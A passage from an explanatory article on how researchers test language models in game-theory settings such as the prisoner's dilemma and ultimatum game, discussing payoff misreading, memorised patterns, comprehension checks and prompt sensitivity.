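If the numbers are penalties, A is always better for the individual, but both players do better if both choose B. Misreading them as rewards produces another prisoner's dilemma with the options reversed. A selfish model that made this mistake would choose B, which the researchers count as cooperation.

This would explain why the personas seem to have the opposite of their intended effect, but no result confirms it. Huynh and colleagues checked that the recorded penalties matched the players' choices, but they acknowledge that this doesn't test whether the models understood the game.

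### Games the models have read about

The training data of language models also includes text about the prisoner's dilemma, including its standard solution and how people play it. A model may therefore repeat a familiar pattern without working out which choices the given payoffs favor. If larger models memorize more of this text, that could partly explain differences between model sizes.

Changing the story is not enough to rule this out. Buscemi and colleagues rewrote the dilemma as a plane crash whose survivors decide whether to hunt together, and described the consequences in words instead of numbers. They report that cooperation remained high, but that the models still identified the prisoner's dilemma when asked. Either a general tendency to cooperate or knowledge of the game could explain this result. They also give no rates for this test, and elsewhere in the paper they say defection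 was more common.

Bin Tareaf used a better test, changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer was wrong. In one version of the repeated game, cooperating was the dominant action, so both selfish and generous players should cooperate in every round.

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 cooperated in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of final rounds. Models also defect at the end of the ordinary game, but here doing so lost the model points. Three of the ten models in this comparison defected in the last round without any incentive to do so. This weakens the evidence for planning in models that cooperate until the last round of an ordinary game and then defect, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's experiment, because some models apparently defect at the end out of habit.

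The same Qwen3 model also seemed to follow a remembered rule in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, and people often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that a responder received 40 points for rejecting. The model's cut-off matched what people do in the ordinary game. It rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting those would have earned it more.

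Only one of the twelve models, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, put its cut-off where the payoffs required. It was also the only model with reasoning training, which may help a model respond to the payoffs it actually faces, but a single model can't establish this. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the games, and their answers did not predict how they played. Whether a model can name the prisoner's dilemma is therefore a poor measure of how much memory affects its choices.

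### Telling misunderstanding from choice

A model may defect to earn more points, or because it misunderstands how to earn them. Fontana and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by asking the models questions with known answers alongside the game. Some questions were about the rules, such as the lowest payoff a player can get in a round or what each player earns for a given pair of moves. Others were about the history, such as what a player did in round 5, or the current state, such as how many points each player has.

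Fontana and colleagues asked these questions after every round in three games of 100 rounds, then used the answers to improve the prompt. With an early version, Llama 2 often miscounted moves and points because it had to add them up from the history. Its answers became almost perfect when the prompt included the totals. The researchers developed the prompt with Llama 2, then found that Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 also understood it well.

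These checks matter most for small models, which are more likely to lose track of the rules or the history. If small models misunderstand a game more often than large ones, differences in their cooperation rates could reflect misunderstanding as well as willingness to cooperate. For instance, a small model that always picks the first option looks kind or selfish depending on which option is listed first.

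How a study handles unclear answers can add to the problem. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, the program prompted the model again when it couldn't interpret a reply, and recorded a defection after three failed attempts. The researchers flagged runs in which this happened in more than 2% of decisions. Without such a check, a small model that often answered in the wrong format would appear to defect more than a larger one, even if both chose the same actions whenever they answered clearly.

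A model can answer comprehension questions correctly and still not use what it knows, as GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes showed. Researchers can test for this by adding a game in which understanding should lead to only one choice. Examples are Bin Tareaf's version with cooperation as the dominant action, and a long game against an opponent that always defects, which Fontana and colleagues used to decide how many past rounds to show.

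In that second test, the amount of history shown determined whether Llama 2 went back to cooperating with the constant defector, but it made no difference to Llama 3 or GPT-3.5. Researchers who showed the models the full history would therefore have found Llama 2 much more forgiving than Llama 3 against this opponent, but with ten rounds of history they would have seen both settle on defection.

### Patterns that survive a change of prompt

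Defenders of the size findings can point out that GPT-4 still refused to forgive under most of the rewordings that Akata and colleagues tried. The exception was the sentence about mistakes, which changed the prompt's content and not just its wording. These checks don't show whether smaller models would rank the same way with every prompt.

Models also respond sensibly to some changes in the incentives. Buscemi and colleagues tested three sets of penalties, for which the grim-trigger formula gives different minimum probabilities of another round:

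| Version | Penalty for mutual cooperation | Penalty for mutual defection | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Conventional | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| Harsh | 5 | 8 | 0.63 |

The games lasted ten rounds, so these thresholds only indicate how favorable the payoffs are to cooperation. Each of the four models cooperated most on average in the mild version, less in the conventional one, and least in the harsh one. This order would be unlikely to appear in four models from different developers if the measurements reflected only wording and habit.

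Kumar and colleagues found a similar size effect in a separate analysis of two plain prompts, which is the most relevant check on the effect of model size. With 41 models, individual models' strong reactions to wording can partly cancel out, which can't happen when comparing only two models. They would not cancel if small models consistently reacted to a wording in one direction, for example because they misunderstood it. Ruling that out would take comprehension questions for every model size and a wider range of prompts, including some that reverse the order of the actions.
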